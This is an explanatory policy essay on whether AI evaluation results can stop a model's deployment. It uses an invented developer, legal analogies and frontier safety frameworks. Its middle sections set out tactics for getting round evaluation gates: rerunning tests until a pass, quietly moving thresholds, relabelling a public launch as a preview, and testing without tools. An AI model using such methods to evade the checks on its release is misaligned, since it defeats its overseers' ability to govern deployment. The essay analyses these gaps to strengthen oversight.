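# Whether an AI evaluation result can stop a deployment: monitoring and enforcement gaps

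## What an evaluation result is and what could make it binding

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Companies that build large AI models run evaluations before release and often afterwards, and some governments and independent organisations run them too. Some tests measure ordinary competence, such as fixing faulty software. Others look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network with little human help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies and governments rely partly on such tests when they make highly consequential decisions about releasing models. It adds that no established mechanism exists for checking, before release, a developer's own judgement that a risk is acceptable. A company can therefore find a model too dangerous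 by a published standard and still release it, unless some arrangement outside the test prevents this.

The companies concerned are mostly *frontier developers*, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators define these developers by the computing power used in training and sometimes by revenue. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the policy database AGORA). Many of these companies have published a *safety framework*, a policy on how they test their models and what they do when a test turns out badly.

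### Thresholds, gates and kinds of deployment

A *threshold* is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a stated consequence should follow. Developers define their thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of three companies. OpenAI's "High" level was based on what a model can do, for example "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's was based on the resulting harm, specifically whether a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold, although the company continued to test for cyber capability. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

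Fixing the level beforehand matters because a score seldom settles by itself whether a model has reached it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed and so far untested method for connecting test evidence to release decisions, gives the arithmetic for a test with no failures. If a failure never occurs in *n* independent trials that resemble real use, the highest failure rate consistent with that record, at confidence *c*, is 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*). At 95 per cent confidence, 29 clean trials put the rate below one in ten, 299 put it below one in a hundred, and 2,995 put it below one in a thousand. The same calculation applies to dangerous skills, so a model that fails to break into a test network 29 times in a row may still succeed almost one time in ten. Anyone who chooses the tolerable rate after seeing the result can choose one that the model happens to meet.

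The *release gate* is the point where someone must decide, on the evidence, whether a system may be deployed. Srivastava stresses that this decision concerns a configured system, which is a model with its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. A test result showing that the bare model is harmless is weak evidence about a product that can run code and browse the web.

Deployment takes several forms. In a public deployment, anyone who signs up can use the model, usually through a website or an API (an interface through which other software sends the model requests). A limited deployment is open only to chosen customers or testers. *Internal deployment* is use inside the company that built the model, before or without any public release. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. Anterola and colleagues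 express the expected harm under a release condition *r* as *s_r* × E[H], where E[H] is the expected harm under public API access and *s_r* is the exposure relative to it. The multiplier *s_r* is 1 for a public API and lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for open weights, since users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers. A company can switch off an API, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

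Legal definitions may cover only some of these forms. Under SB 53, to "deploy" means to make a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given to a third party mainly for evaluation. It also excludes the developer's own use, which the statute covers in separate provisions.

An *override* is a decision to deploy despite a result that, under the applicable rule, should prevent deployment. *Enforcement* is action by someone other than the decision-maker that stops, reverses or penalizes a breach. A result is *binding* if anyone who disregards it can be stopped by someone else or becomes liable to a sanction. If a chief executive can override a result without consequence, the result is not binding, however firmly the policy is worded.

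### An invented case

The following company, its model and all the figures are invented. Fennmark is a frontier developer based in California, with annual revenue of two billion dollars and customers in the United States and Europe. It trained its newest model with more than 10^26 operations. Under its published safety framework, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it completes an attack on a simulated, reasonably well defended company network, without human help, in at least three out of ten attempts. Fennmark commits in the framework not to deploy such a model publicly until two safeguards work: a filter that blocks requests for attacks and an identity check for customers who want advanced security features. The chief executive decides whether to release the model.

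The new model succeeds in six attempts out of ten. The filter still lets too many attack requests through, the identity check is planned but not built, and the engineers are asking for two months. A rival released a comparable model last week, and management wants to launch through the public API in ten days. So far, only Fennmark's staff know the result.

Real companies face commercial pressure like that in the story. Anterola and colleagues argue that a company which loosens its thresholds, or makes them harder to check, pushes its competitors to do the same and give up stricter safeguards. They note that Google DeepMind wrote in its own framework that its measures reduce risk to society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Fennmark's management could reasonably make the same point: if the rival's model is already out, waiting two months reduces risk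 less than it would have a month ago. That argument concerns whether the rule is a good one and leaves open whether it is binding.

### Ignoring a result, answering it with safeguards, disputing it

Reports of a company "releasing a model that crossed its danger line" can describe quite different conduct. Suppose Fennmark launches on the tenth day with the filter unfinished. It has then ignored the result, and if the chief executive knowingly decided to launch, that decision was an override. In Srivastava's scheme, a company records such an exception with a reason, the name of the person who approved it and an expiry date, but the exception does not change the evidence. To record it honestly, Fennmark would have to write that the model is over the line and that the company is launching anyway.

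Suppose instead that Fennmark waits two months, finishes both safeguards and then launches. The model is just as capable and still over the threshold, but the company has kept its word. Many frameworks allow this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy, since rewritten, under which the company could deploy a model that stayed sufficiently far below the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed such a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. The case for deployment then depends on whether the safeguards work, which also has to be tested. Where the possible harm is grave, Srivastava would give no credit to a control whose measured performance misses the limit set for it,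 such as Fennmark's leaky filter.

Fennmark's engineers might instead challenge the test by arguing that the simulated networks were easier to attack than real ones. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which draws its examples from automated driving, gives several legitimate grounds for such an objection, including that the event measured may not represent the capability claimed and that the test conditions may differ from those in which people will use the system. Tests do contain errors, and people should be free to point them out. But a successful objection only removes the evidence of danger, without showing that the system is safe. Srivastava classes a claim with inadequate evidence as "unresolved", refuses to treat unresolved as safe, and would not allow full deployment while a claim tied to a grave consequence remains unresolved. So if the engineers are right about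 the networks, the next step is a better test, and launching on day ten "pending review" would still be ignoring the result.

### Advice, promise, duty and barrier

What the result can do to Fennmark's plans depends on its standing, and there are four kinds.

An evaluation result may be advice. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the Institute tests the models companies choose to submit and cannot compel changes to them. If the Institute repeated Fennmark's test and got the same six out of ten, management could still decline to act on the finding, even though it came from experts and might be embarrassing.

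An evaluation result may trigger a promise that the developer made to itself, which is what most safety frameworks contain. These promises differ in strength. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta committed to not releasing a model with a "high" risk, Microsoft to further review and mitigation, and NVIDIA, at its top risk level, to a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which nine of twelve published policies contained conditions for halting deployment. The weakness of such promises is that the developer can change or waive them. Fennmark's board, for example, could move the threshold from three attempts in ten to seven on the ninth day.

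A legal duty removes that freedom, at least in part, because someone else can now demand that the developer keep its promise. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so the state can hold Fennmark to what was previously only its own policy. But the content of the duty still comes from the developer's promise. The statute refers to thresholds that the developer uses and does not set a level of cyber capability at which a release becomes unlawful. Binding rules are also uncommon elsewhere. Of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, 22 percent were in binding law.

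Finally, the result may operate a physical or technical barrier. Fennmark's servers could be built so that no model reaches the public API until an outside evaluator has added a cryptographic signature. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) offers a test for when a rule can work like this, devised for AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. The test has three conditions: the event must be observable before or as it happens, the rule must be crisp enough for a machine to apply, and the intervention must come early enough to reduce the risk. If one of these fails but good logs survive, the most anyone can do is audit afterwards. A machine can apply a rule stated as "three attempts in ten", but not one stated as "additional expected harm at severe scale", because somebody has to judge what the harm would be. If Fennmark's own managers hold a key that lets them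 sign in the evaluator's place, the barrier depends on their promise not to use it.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluation itself "functions as an enforcement mechanism" because it turns norms into measurable conditions and links them to decisions such as approval or rollback. That may be true of a company whose release software acts on the scores and whose managers don't override it. But the enforcement there comes from the link between scores and decisions, which a test doesn't provide by itself. Koch and Wellbrock's account is more accurate. They say that evaluation establishes whether outcomes were good and governance sets out what should be allowed, but neither identifies the point at which an obligation binds a particular action.

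### The six links

Six things must be in place for the result to bind Fennmark against its management's wishes, and if any one of them is missing, the launch can go ahead.

1. **A valid result.** If the simulated attack does not measure what the threshold describes, Fennmark can reject the finding with good reason, and an authority that relied on it is likely to lose the argument.
2. **A rule that attaches a consequence.** Without one, six out of ten is an interesting number. Schwab and colleagues found that most provisions on evaluation name a kind of test and leave the threshold, the benchmark and the condition for failure unspecified.
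3. **A decision-maker.** Somebody identifiable has to apply the rule at the gate. Otherwise the launch happens because it was in the calendar, with the safety team assuming that the product team had decided and the product team assuming the reverse.
4. **Someone who can detect a breach.** Only Fennmark's staff know the score, and to everyone else day ten looks like an ordinary product launch. Among 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues examined, 56 percent gave no indication of who would notice a violation. Of the remainder, just 14 percent identified a monitor other than the regulated party.
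5. **An authority that can stop it.** Suppose an employee does report the result on day eight. An agency that can only ask questions or publish its concerns will still be doing so on day ten. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in the same study had an evaluation body, and only the European Union's, the European AI Office, could act on what it found.
6. **A sanction.** An order that Fennmark can disobey at no cost is a request. A fine smaller than the profit from keeping up with the rival is a price, and management may decide to pay it.

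Companies often heed bad results even when no authority can make them, out of conviction or fear for their reputation. The chain is for cases where the people deciding on deployment have seen the result and still want to proceed.

The last two links, the power to stop a launch and the sanction, overlap, and under the definition above either could make a result binding, but they protect different things. With a sanction alone, Fennmark's model stays in use during the legal dispute, and attackers can use it in the meantime. A power to stop the launch without a sanction works only on a company that is willing to obey. A technical barrier can shorten the chain by making the breach impossible, provided somebody other than management controls it, but it still needs a valid result, a rule and a person entitled to lift it.

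Lawmakers have trouble fully specifying even simpler requirements. Schwab and colleagues argue that a duty to report serious AI incidents cannot be enforced in practice unless it specifies a body to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 operative provisions on incident reporting they found across the twenty jurisdictions, three stated both a deadline and a consequence.

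## Why records and decision rules do not stop a deployment

Fennmark could fix part of the chain itself, without waiting for a law. It could keep a record that lets an outsider reconstruct the release decision, and it could set the decision rule before anyone runs the test. Writers on AI governance often recommend both, with good reason. But Fennmark could do both conscientiously and still launch on day ten, because neither gives anyone the power to refuse the chief executive.

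### What a complete record contains

*Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct which evidence, which rule and which person stood behind a decision. For a release, that takes six entries.

| Entry | What Fennmark would write | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights, prompts, tools and filter that customers will get | Nobody can tell whether the company released the system it tested |
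| Test | The simulated networks, the time limit, the tools the model had | Nobody can repeat or criticise the test |
| Result | Six successes in ten, with logs of all ten attempts | A summary such as "moderate risk" replaces the number |
| Rule | Safety framework, version 4, cyber clause: three in ten | The company can later claim that a different rule applied |
| Approver | The chief executive, by name, with date and time | Responsibility dissolves into "the business decided" |
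| Reason | "A rival's comparable model is already available" | Nobody can check the argument or learn from it |

Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, turns a list of this sort into a format that software can check. The format is designed for systems that make fast automated decisions, such as fraud detection. Solozobov first surveyed more than 25 existing formats and found none that covered the model's output, the rule, the other systems involved and the human part of the decision together. Every entry in the new format must state whether a person overrode the system. If someone did, the entry must also give the original output, its replacement, the time, the person and the reason, and the software rejects an entry that lacks any of these. Each entry also carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its own contents and the entry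 before it, so that changes to old entries can be detected.

The software checks only the form of an entry, so a reason field that reads "commercial priority" is as valid as one with four pages of analysis. The hash exposes tampering but does not prevent it. Solozobov notes that in an older design for secure logs, someone who has taken over the system can still delete entries or add false ones.

### Settling the rule before the test

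*Decision discipline* means fixing the threshold, the person responsible and the consequence before the test, and recording every exception afterwards. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, express the threshold as an inequality. Let D be a decision, such as "deploy this model", and E the available evidence. Conf(D | E) is the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the evidence justifies the decision. The organisation should take the decision if and only if

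Conf(D | E) > τ(D),

where τ(D) is a bar that depends on how much is at stake and on which kind of mistake would be worse. Srivastava and Sah leave the number open but insist that the organisation specify it in advance.

A textbook calculation shows why the timing matters, though it simplifies their idea by treating the confidence as a probability *p* that the model is safe enough. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model causes a loss *L* and holding back a safe one causes a loss *W*. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L* from releasing and *pW* from waiting, so releasing is better only when *p* > *L*/(*L* + *W*). If *L* is 99 times *W*, Fennmark needs 99 per cent confidence. If a rival then launches and management decides that *W* is ten times what it had assumed, the threshold drops to about 91 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. The new estimate may be right,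 but if Fennmark had fixed the threshold beforehand, management would at least have to admit that it was changing the rule.

The consequence has to be equally specific, for example "no public deployment until both safeguards work". A developer can satisfy "escalate for further review" by holding a meeting, without postponing the launch.

Srivastava and Sah illustrate the value of good evidence with two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and report the same 94 per cent accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model in a randomised rollout, logs the cases in which clinicians disagree with it, and keeps an audit trail. Hospital B let clinicians adopt the model where they found it helpful and has only the accuracy figure. Only Hospital A can defend its decision to deploy with high confidence, but both hospitals are using the model. The inequality describes when a decision is justified, but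 it does not stop an organisation from deploying without that justification. Where confidence falls short, Srivastava and Sah recommend deferring the decision, adding compensating controls, or accepting that the evidence does not yet warrant a decision, but this advice is addressed to the same people who want to proceed.

### What the attribution proposition proves

Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, state formally what a good record can provide. They discuss AI agents, such as one that books travel, and the rules that software should check each time an agent acts. They call a machine-checkable rule a *specification*. Their argument also applies fairly easily to release decisions, because a safety framework is also a rule with versions and an owner.

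A specification has traceability, in the paper's narrower sense, if every decision under it carries a pointer to the version of the rule that authorised or forbade the action. The record should also identify the clause and the responsible authority. A specification has governability if it has an owner, procedures for changing and retiring it, and a policy on how long to keep it. One of the paper's examples is a specification for an agent that suggests doses of medicine. It names a clinical safety committee as its authority, requires two named officers to sign off on each new version, and requires audit records to be kept for seven years.

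According to their Proposition 1, if a specification F has both properties, an investigator can link an enforcement decision and the record of a later incident to the same version label, v(F), and can attribute the incident to the rule that authorised it or failed to forbid it. If F lacks either property, the investigator cannot make that attribution.

The proof uses two look-ups to get an investigator from the incident to the rule and its owner. The first finds the label v(F) in the log entry, where traceability guarantees it will be. The second uses that label to find the rule's text and the responsible authority, and governability guarantees that the text has been kept and that there is such an authority. Without traceability, at least one entry has no label, so the first look-up fails for that entry. The second can fail without governability if someone has overwritten the text that the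 label points to.

The positive half of Kumar and Jha's result is sound, almost by definition, as they acknowledge. The negative half claims more than they prove. They concede in the proof that evidence from outside the audit trail could still connect a decision to its rule, and an old email or a witness is often enough. One missing label also leaves the other entries intact.

The proposition covers only incidents that a rule allowed or failed to forbid, so it does not cover Fennmark, whose framework forbade the launch. Both look-ups still work, because the entry cites version 4, which contains the cyber clause and names the chief executive as the person who decides. The investigator learns exactly which rule the company broke and who broke it, but the entries had no effect on the launch.

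Kumar and Jha want enforceable rules, so their design puts a separate program between the agent and its tools to block whatever the specification forbids. That program does the blocking, and a team can build the record without it, as their own prototype, CARMA, shows. They list its traceability and governability as implemented, though not yet independently validated, while its mediation of a possibly hostile agent's actions is still in progress. They expect that good specifications would let people trace a failure to a rule and revise the rule, but they don't promise that failures would end.

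If Fennmark had only a release log, people could only audit its rule afterwards, according to the test that Koch and Wellbrock propose for agents.

### Four ways to disregard a result and keep the record complete

An open override is the simplest way to launch despite a decision rule. Fennmark's chief executive could approve the launch, and every entry in the record would still be true. An override may sometimes be right, for example if the model would help defenders stop an attack already under way. But the launch goes ahead whether the reason is good or bad. Solozobov also worries about what he calls "override accumulation", in which people gradually get used to overrides until reviewers no longer notice them.

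If the board changes the threshold to seven in ten on the ninth day, in version 5 of the framework, the release complies and the records are tidier, because the board has followed its procedure for changing the rule, archived version 4 and minuted its reasons. Boards do need to revise thresholds, since the original number may have rested on a poor test. One way to judge a revision is to ask whether the board would have made it if the model had scored two in ten. The archive will show the order of events, but usually only people can answer that question.

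Repeated testing works through chance. Take a model whose true success rate is 35 per cent, just above Fennmark's line of three in ten, and assume that the attempts are independent. The probability of two successes or fewer in a run of ten is

0.65^10 + 10 × 0.35 × 0.65^9 + 45 × 0.35^2 × 0.65^8 ≈ 0.26.

So the model passes about one run in four by luck. If Fennmark repeats the run until the model passes, the chance of at least one pass is about 60 per cent within three runs and 78 per cent within five. A model with a true rate of 60 per cent has only about a 1.2 per cent chance of passing each run, so Fennmark would need more than fifty runs for an even chance. If the test is automated and cheap, fifty runs may take a weekend. The company can log each run truthfully and cite the last one in the release decision. Anyone who pooled all the attempts would see the true rate, but the rule specified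 "ten attempts" and did not mention pooling. Repetition is legitimate after a change, such as a repaired test or a new safeguard, but otherwise suspicious.

A company can avoid a conflict between an evaluation result and its deployment rule by narrowing what the rule or the test covers. Fennmark promised not to deploy such a model *publicly*. It could call the launch a preview, open it to a hundred thousand existing customers and declare that the clause does not apply. Restricting access to twenty vetted security testers would be a real precaution, but a preview that large mainly changes what the release is called. Fennmark could also test the model without the software tools that the finished product will give it, record the configuration accurately and report a low score.

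A format like Solozobov's would record only the open override as an override. Under version 5 of the framework, or after a lucky fifth run, the entry would correctly show that no override occurred. His format then requires the fields for the original and overriding outputs to stay empty. An auditor could still find the change by comparing rule versions or reading the logs of earlier runs. But an auditor who only counted overrides would rate a company that quietly moved its threshold above one that admitted breaking its rule.

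Stricter decision rules can close some of these routes. Fennmark could fix the number of runs in advance and pool their results, define "public" by the number of users, and apply new thresholds only to untested models. These rules would make evasion more embarrassing and easier to prove, but the board that adopts them can also repeal them.

### Visibility without force, and force without visibility

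*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the computing power available for training AI. It distinguishes traceability, which shows where chips are and who uses them, from regulation, which gives someone authority to act on that knowledge. The paper argues that neither is adequate alone, since voluntary disclosures provide traceability without regulatory force, and a law "on paper with no means of oversight" provides regulation without traceability.

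Al Ramiah and colleagues explain why by comparing governance with taxation. A tax code defines what people owe, withholding collects much of it from wages before anyone can spend it, and audits look for what was missed. If there were only a code, payment would depend on goodwill. Collectors would miss whatever taxpayers hid if there were no audits, and auditors would have no standard to check accounts against if there were no code. Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude that "governance without enforcement is ignored", which they offer as a design principle without measurements to support it. The claim is too strong, since many firms obey rules that nobody polices. It can be tested against some existing laws, which require an assessment but don't dictate the decision that follows.

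### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), a United States federal statute, requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must describe the expected effects, including unavoidable ones, and the alternatives. This resembles a mandatory evaluation before deployment, with a public report.

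The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) shows the limits of the duty. The Forest Service was considering a permit for a large ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. In a study of almost 150 pages, it compared five levels of development and considered 75 animal species. It predicted that numbers would fall for 31 of them and that two would disappear from the area. The state's Department of Game warned that a migratory herd of more than 30,000 mule deer in the area most likely to suffer could shrink by over half. The Forest Service estimated a 15 per cent loss and summarised the state's view in the study. It then decided to issue the permit at the second-highest level of development, with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers.

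Four organisations challenged the decision. A court of appeals agreed with them that NEPA required agencies to reduce the harm they identified, and that the Forest Service needed a developed plan for doing so. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that an agency must discuss possible remedies in reasonable detail but need not adopt any. The Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so if the Forest Service had followed the procedure, it could lawfully have preferred skiing "notwithstanding the loss of 15 percent, 50 percent, or even 100 percent" of the herd.

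NEPA is stronger than a voluntary disclosure because courts enforce the duty to prepare an impact statement. But in the case of the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a corporation owned by the federal government, could remove that obstacle by completing the paperwork. Quimbee's *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* recounts that local residents sued because the project did not meet NEPA's requirements, and a federal court halted it until the Authority filed an impact statement.

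Several months later, a scientist discovered the snail darter, a small fish, in the affected waters. A different statute, the Endangered Species Act of 1973, then applied. It requires every federal agency to ensure that its actions are not likely to jeopardise the survival of an endangered species. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the trial court found that the dam would probably jeopardise the fish's survival, but refused to stop a project so close to completion. The court of appeals disagreed and barred the Authority from completing the dam until Congress exempted it, the fish came off the endangered list, or officials redefined the fish's critical habitat. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed that decision.

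The same agency faced two kinds of assessment for the same nearly finished dam. NEPA required the Authority to find out what the dam would do. The Endangered Species Act attached a prohibition to one particular finding, which opponents could take to court, and a judge could then order the work to stop. The quality of the record explains little of the difference, since the Sandy Butte study was long, candid and, in the Supreme Court's view, adequate.

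The power to make exceptions also moved from the agency to Congress. Under NEPA, the agency that wanted to build could decide that the benefits outweighed the damage. Under the order in *Hill*, the finding bound the Authority, and only Congress could exempt the dam. EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter* notes that Congress later did so, after Tennessee lawmakers had pressed for it. A rule of that type would still allow Fennmark to release a model in an emergency, but somebody other than its chief executive would have to authorise it.

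### New York City's hiring-tool law

Local Law 144 applies the assessment model directly to AI, covering automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotion in New York City. According to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), employers that use these tools have had to commission an independent bias audit every year since July 2023, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance.

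The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For a tool that selects candidates, the main measure is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

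Local Law 144 requires an assessment before deployment but attaches no consequence to a bad ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has met its audit duty as fully as one that publishes 0.98, and the law lets both keep using their tools. Its penalties, which Langley puts at $500 and upwards, apply to employers that skip the audit, the summary or the notice. A rejected candidate could still sue under other laws that prohibit discrimination.

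Employers appear to comply poorly even with the duty to disclose. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in twenty had a visible audit. The study does not establish that the others broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, and an employer with no covered tool has nothing to post. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is exempt or evading the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

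They also found that nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8, and suggested that employers' discretion may explain this too. An employer that expects a low ratio has a reason to conclude that the law does not cover its tool. Employers would then be using the law's own definitions to narrow its scope in practice. The figures are equally compatible with a more charitable explanation, that the employers that published were the ones with careful vendors.

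The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the Department had found one. Nobody had yet proved those violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a rate for the whole city. Still, the two sets of reviewers differed by 17 to 1, which is hard to explain by differences in judgement alone. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased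 risk for employers* (2026).

According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post their audits. A regulator that relies on published records is least effective against firms that don't publish them. The Department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and Timko and Schmidt expect stronger and more structured enforcement, which should produce more audits and notices. But even if every covered employer complied, Local Law 144 would still allow an employer with a ratio of 0.4 to keep using its tool.

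### What records can do

Defenders of records can accept that a record never blocks a release and still point out that people behave differently when they know others may read what they sign. The Supreme Court took this view of NEPA in *Robertson*. It expected the duty to write detailed statements to put pressure on agencies, and early study to catch important effects before an agency had committed its resources. The Sandy Butte decision partly fits this view. The Forest Service chose less than the maximum level of development, and the regional forester ordered officials to identify and carry out measures to reduce the harm. However, the Forest Service might have shown the same restraint without the study.

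This kind of deterrence depends on a reader who can impose consequences on the signer. At a federal agency, the readers include courts, legislators and opponents with lawyers. If Fennmark's log stays inside the company, its only readers work for the person who signed it. An internal log can still restrain a chief executive who fears a leak or a future inquiry, but it will do less if the board also wants to launch and nobody outside knows the log exists.

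Records also inform people who have their own powers to act. Much of the predicted damage around Sandy Butte would have come from private building on land outside the Forest Service's control. The study gave the county and the state notice and listed measures they could take, such as changing zoning and limiting wood stoves. The case for disclosure is strongest when, as here, readers can act without the agency's permission. Fennmark's test result could be useful in the same way to companies that defend networks, if they learned of it before the launch and had time to strengthen their systems. Publication three months after the launch would mostly be of historical interest. NEPA requires a public draft before the decision, but an ordinary release log has no such timetable.

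The last benefit of a signed override is that it proves Fennmark's chief executive knew about the result. Without a record, the chief executive can later claim never to have seen it. A court can use the document wherever the law treats a knowing breach more severely than an ignorant one. The record helps only if it survives, an investigator can obtain it, and a legal duty makes the knowledge relevant. If no law forbade the launch, proof that the chief executive knew about the result does not show a breach.

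Companies also have a reason to avoid creating records that prove they knew about a problem. Because a signed override can be damaging evidence, a lawyer may advise management to run fewer tests, describe results vaguely or make the decision by phone. Employers have a similar incentive under Local Law 144, because an employer that decides the law doesn't cover its software never has to explain a bad ratio. A duty to keep records therefore works best when the company must also run the test and someone outside the company can check that it did.

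## How developers bind themselves to test results, and how they release themselves

Fennmark's cyber clause is a promise the company made to itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the same kind of promise in their safety frameworks. Each company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether to release it and whether to change the threshold. The frameworks differ mainly in how many people must agree before a model with a bad result is released, and in how much the company must publish about the decision.

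### Anthropic's route from test to release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It covers four dangers: help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, help with new types of these weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and AI that automates research. It still has no cyber threshold, so a result like Fennmark's would not trigger anything specific in the policy.

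Anthropic defines the research threshold in the most detail. The threshold is crossed if the company's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automation. The acceleration has to double the rate of progress. In a footnote's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple over a normal period, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate fits two such periods into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. No single test can measure such a gain. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so its rule leaves far more to judgement than Fennmark's three attempts in ten.

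Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve the report and make the final decision on any deployment that depends on it. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can elect directors, only after deciding. Anthropic can deploy a new model before the next report, but it promises to publish a separate analysis when it deploys one that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

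The board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead leans heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the danger that other companies' systems pose anyway. Fennmark's management would need this argument, since its main point is that a rival has already launched. Under Anthropic's procedure, the chief executive could not accept the argument alone. But this requirement would apply only if the chief executive and the officer first acknowledged that their case depended on marginal risk.

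The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives staff reports of breaches. Anthropic has tried to limit the dangers of combining these roles. Staff can report anonymously and to someone other than the officer, a complaint about the officer goes to at least one board member, and an outside party reviews compliance about once a year. That review covers procedure, not whether the decisions were sound.

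Anthropic publishes the Risk Reports with redactions. It must obtain an outside review if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits important information, or if the Trust asks for one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreement, but they have no veto. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published a second version of the review in May to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Customers had been using Opus 4.6 since February. METR was assessing the argument, and the risk may well have been as low as Anthropic thought, but Anthropic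 had offered that argument as its reason for going ahead.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy used to contain a much firmer promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, recounts that the first version, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the protections each would need. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped that commitment.

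Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that the total risk depends on all developers, so if one pauses to build safeguards while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The developer that pauses also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent.

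The timing also allows a less flattering reading. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written on its public page for the policy that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of the research thresholds, and that ruling this out took more subjective assessments than it would like. The old rules were about to become burdensome, and the measurements that would have triggered them were poor. Either fact could have motivated Anthropic to rewrite the policy, but only the poor measurements were a good reason to do so.

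Anthropic now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. What remains of the pledge is in an appendix, where its promises depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
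| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their protections |
| A competitor has adopted a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

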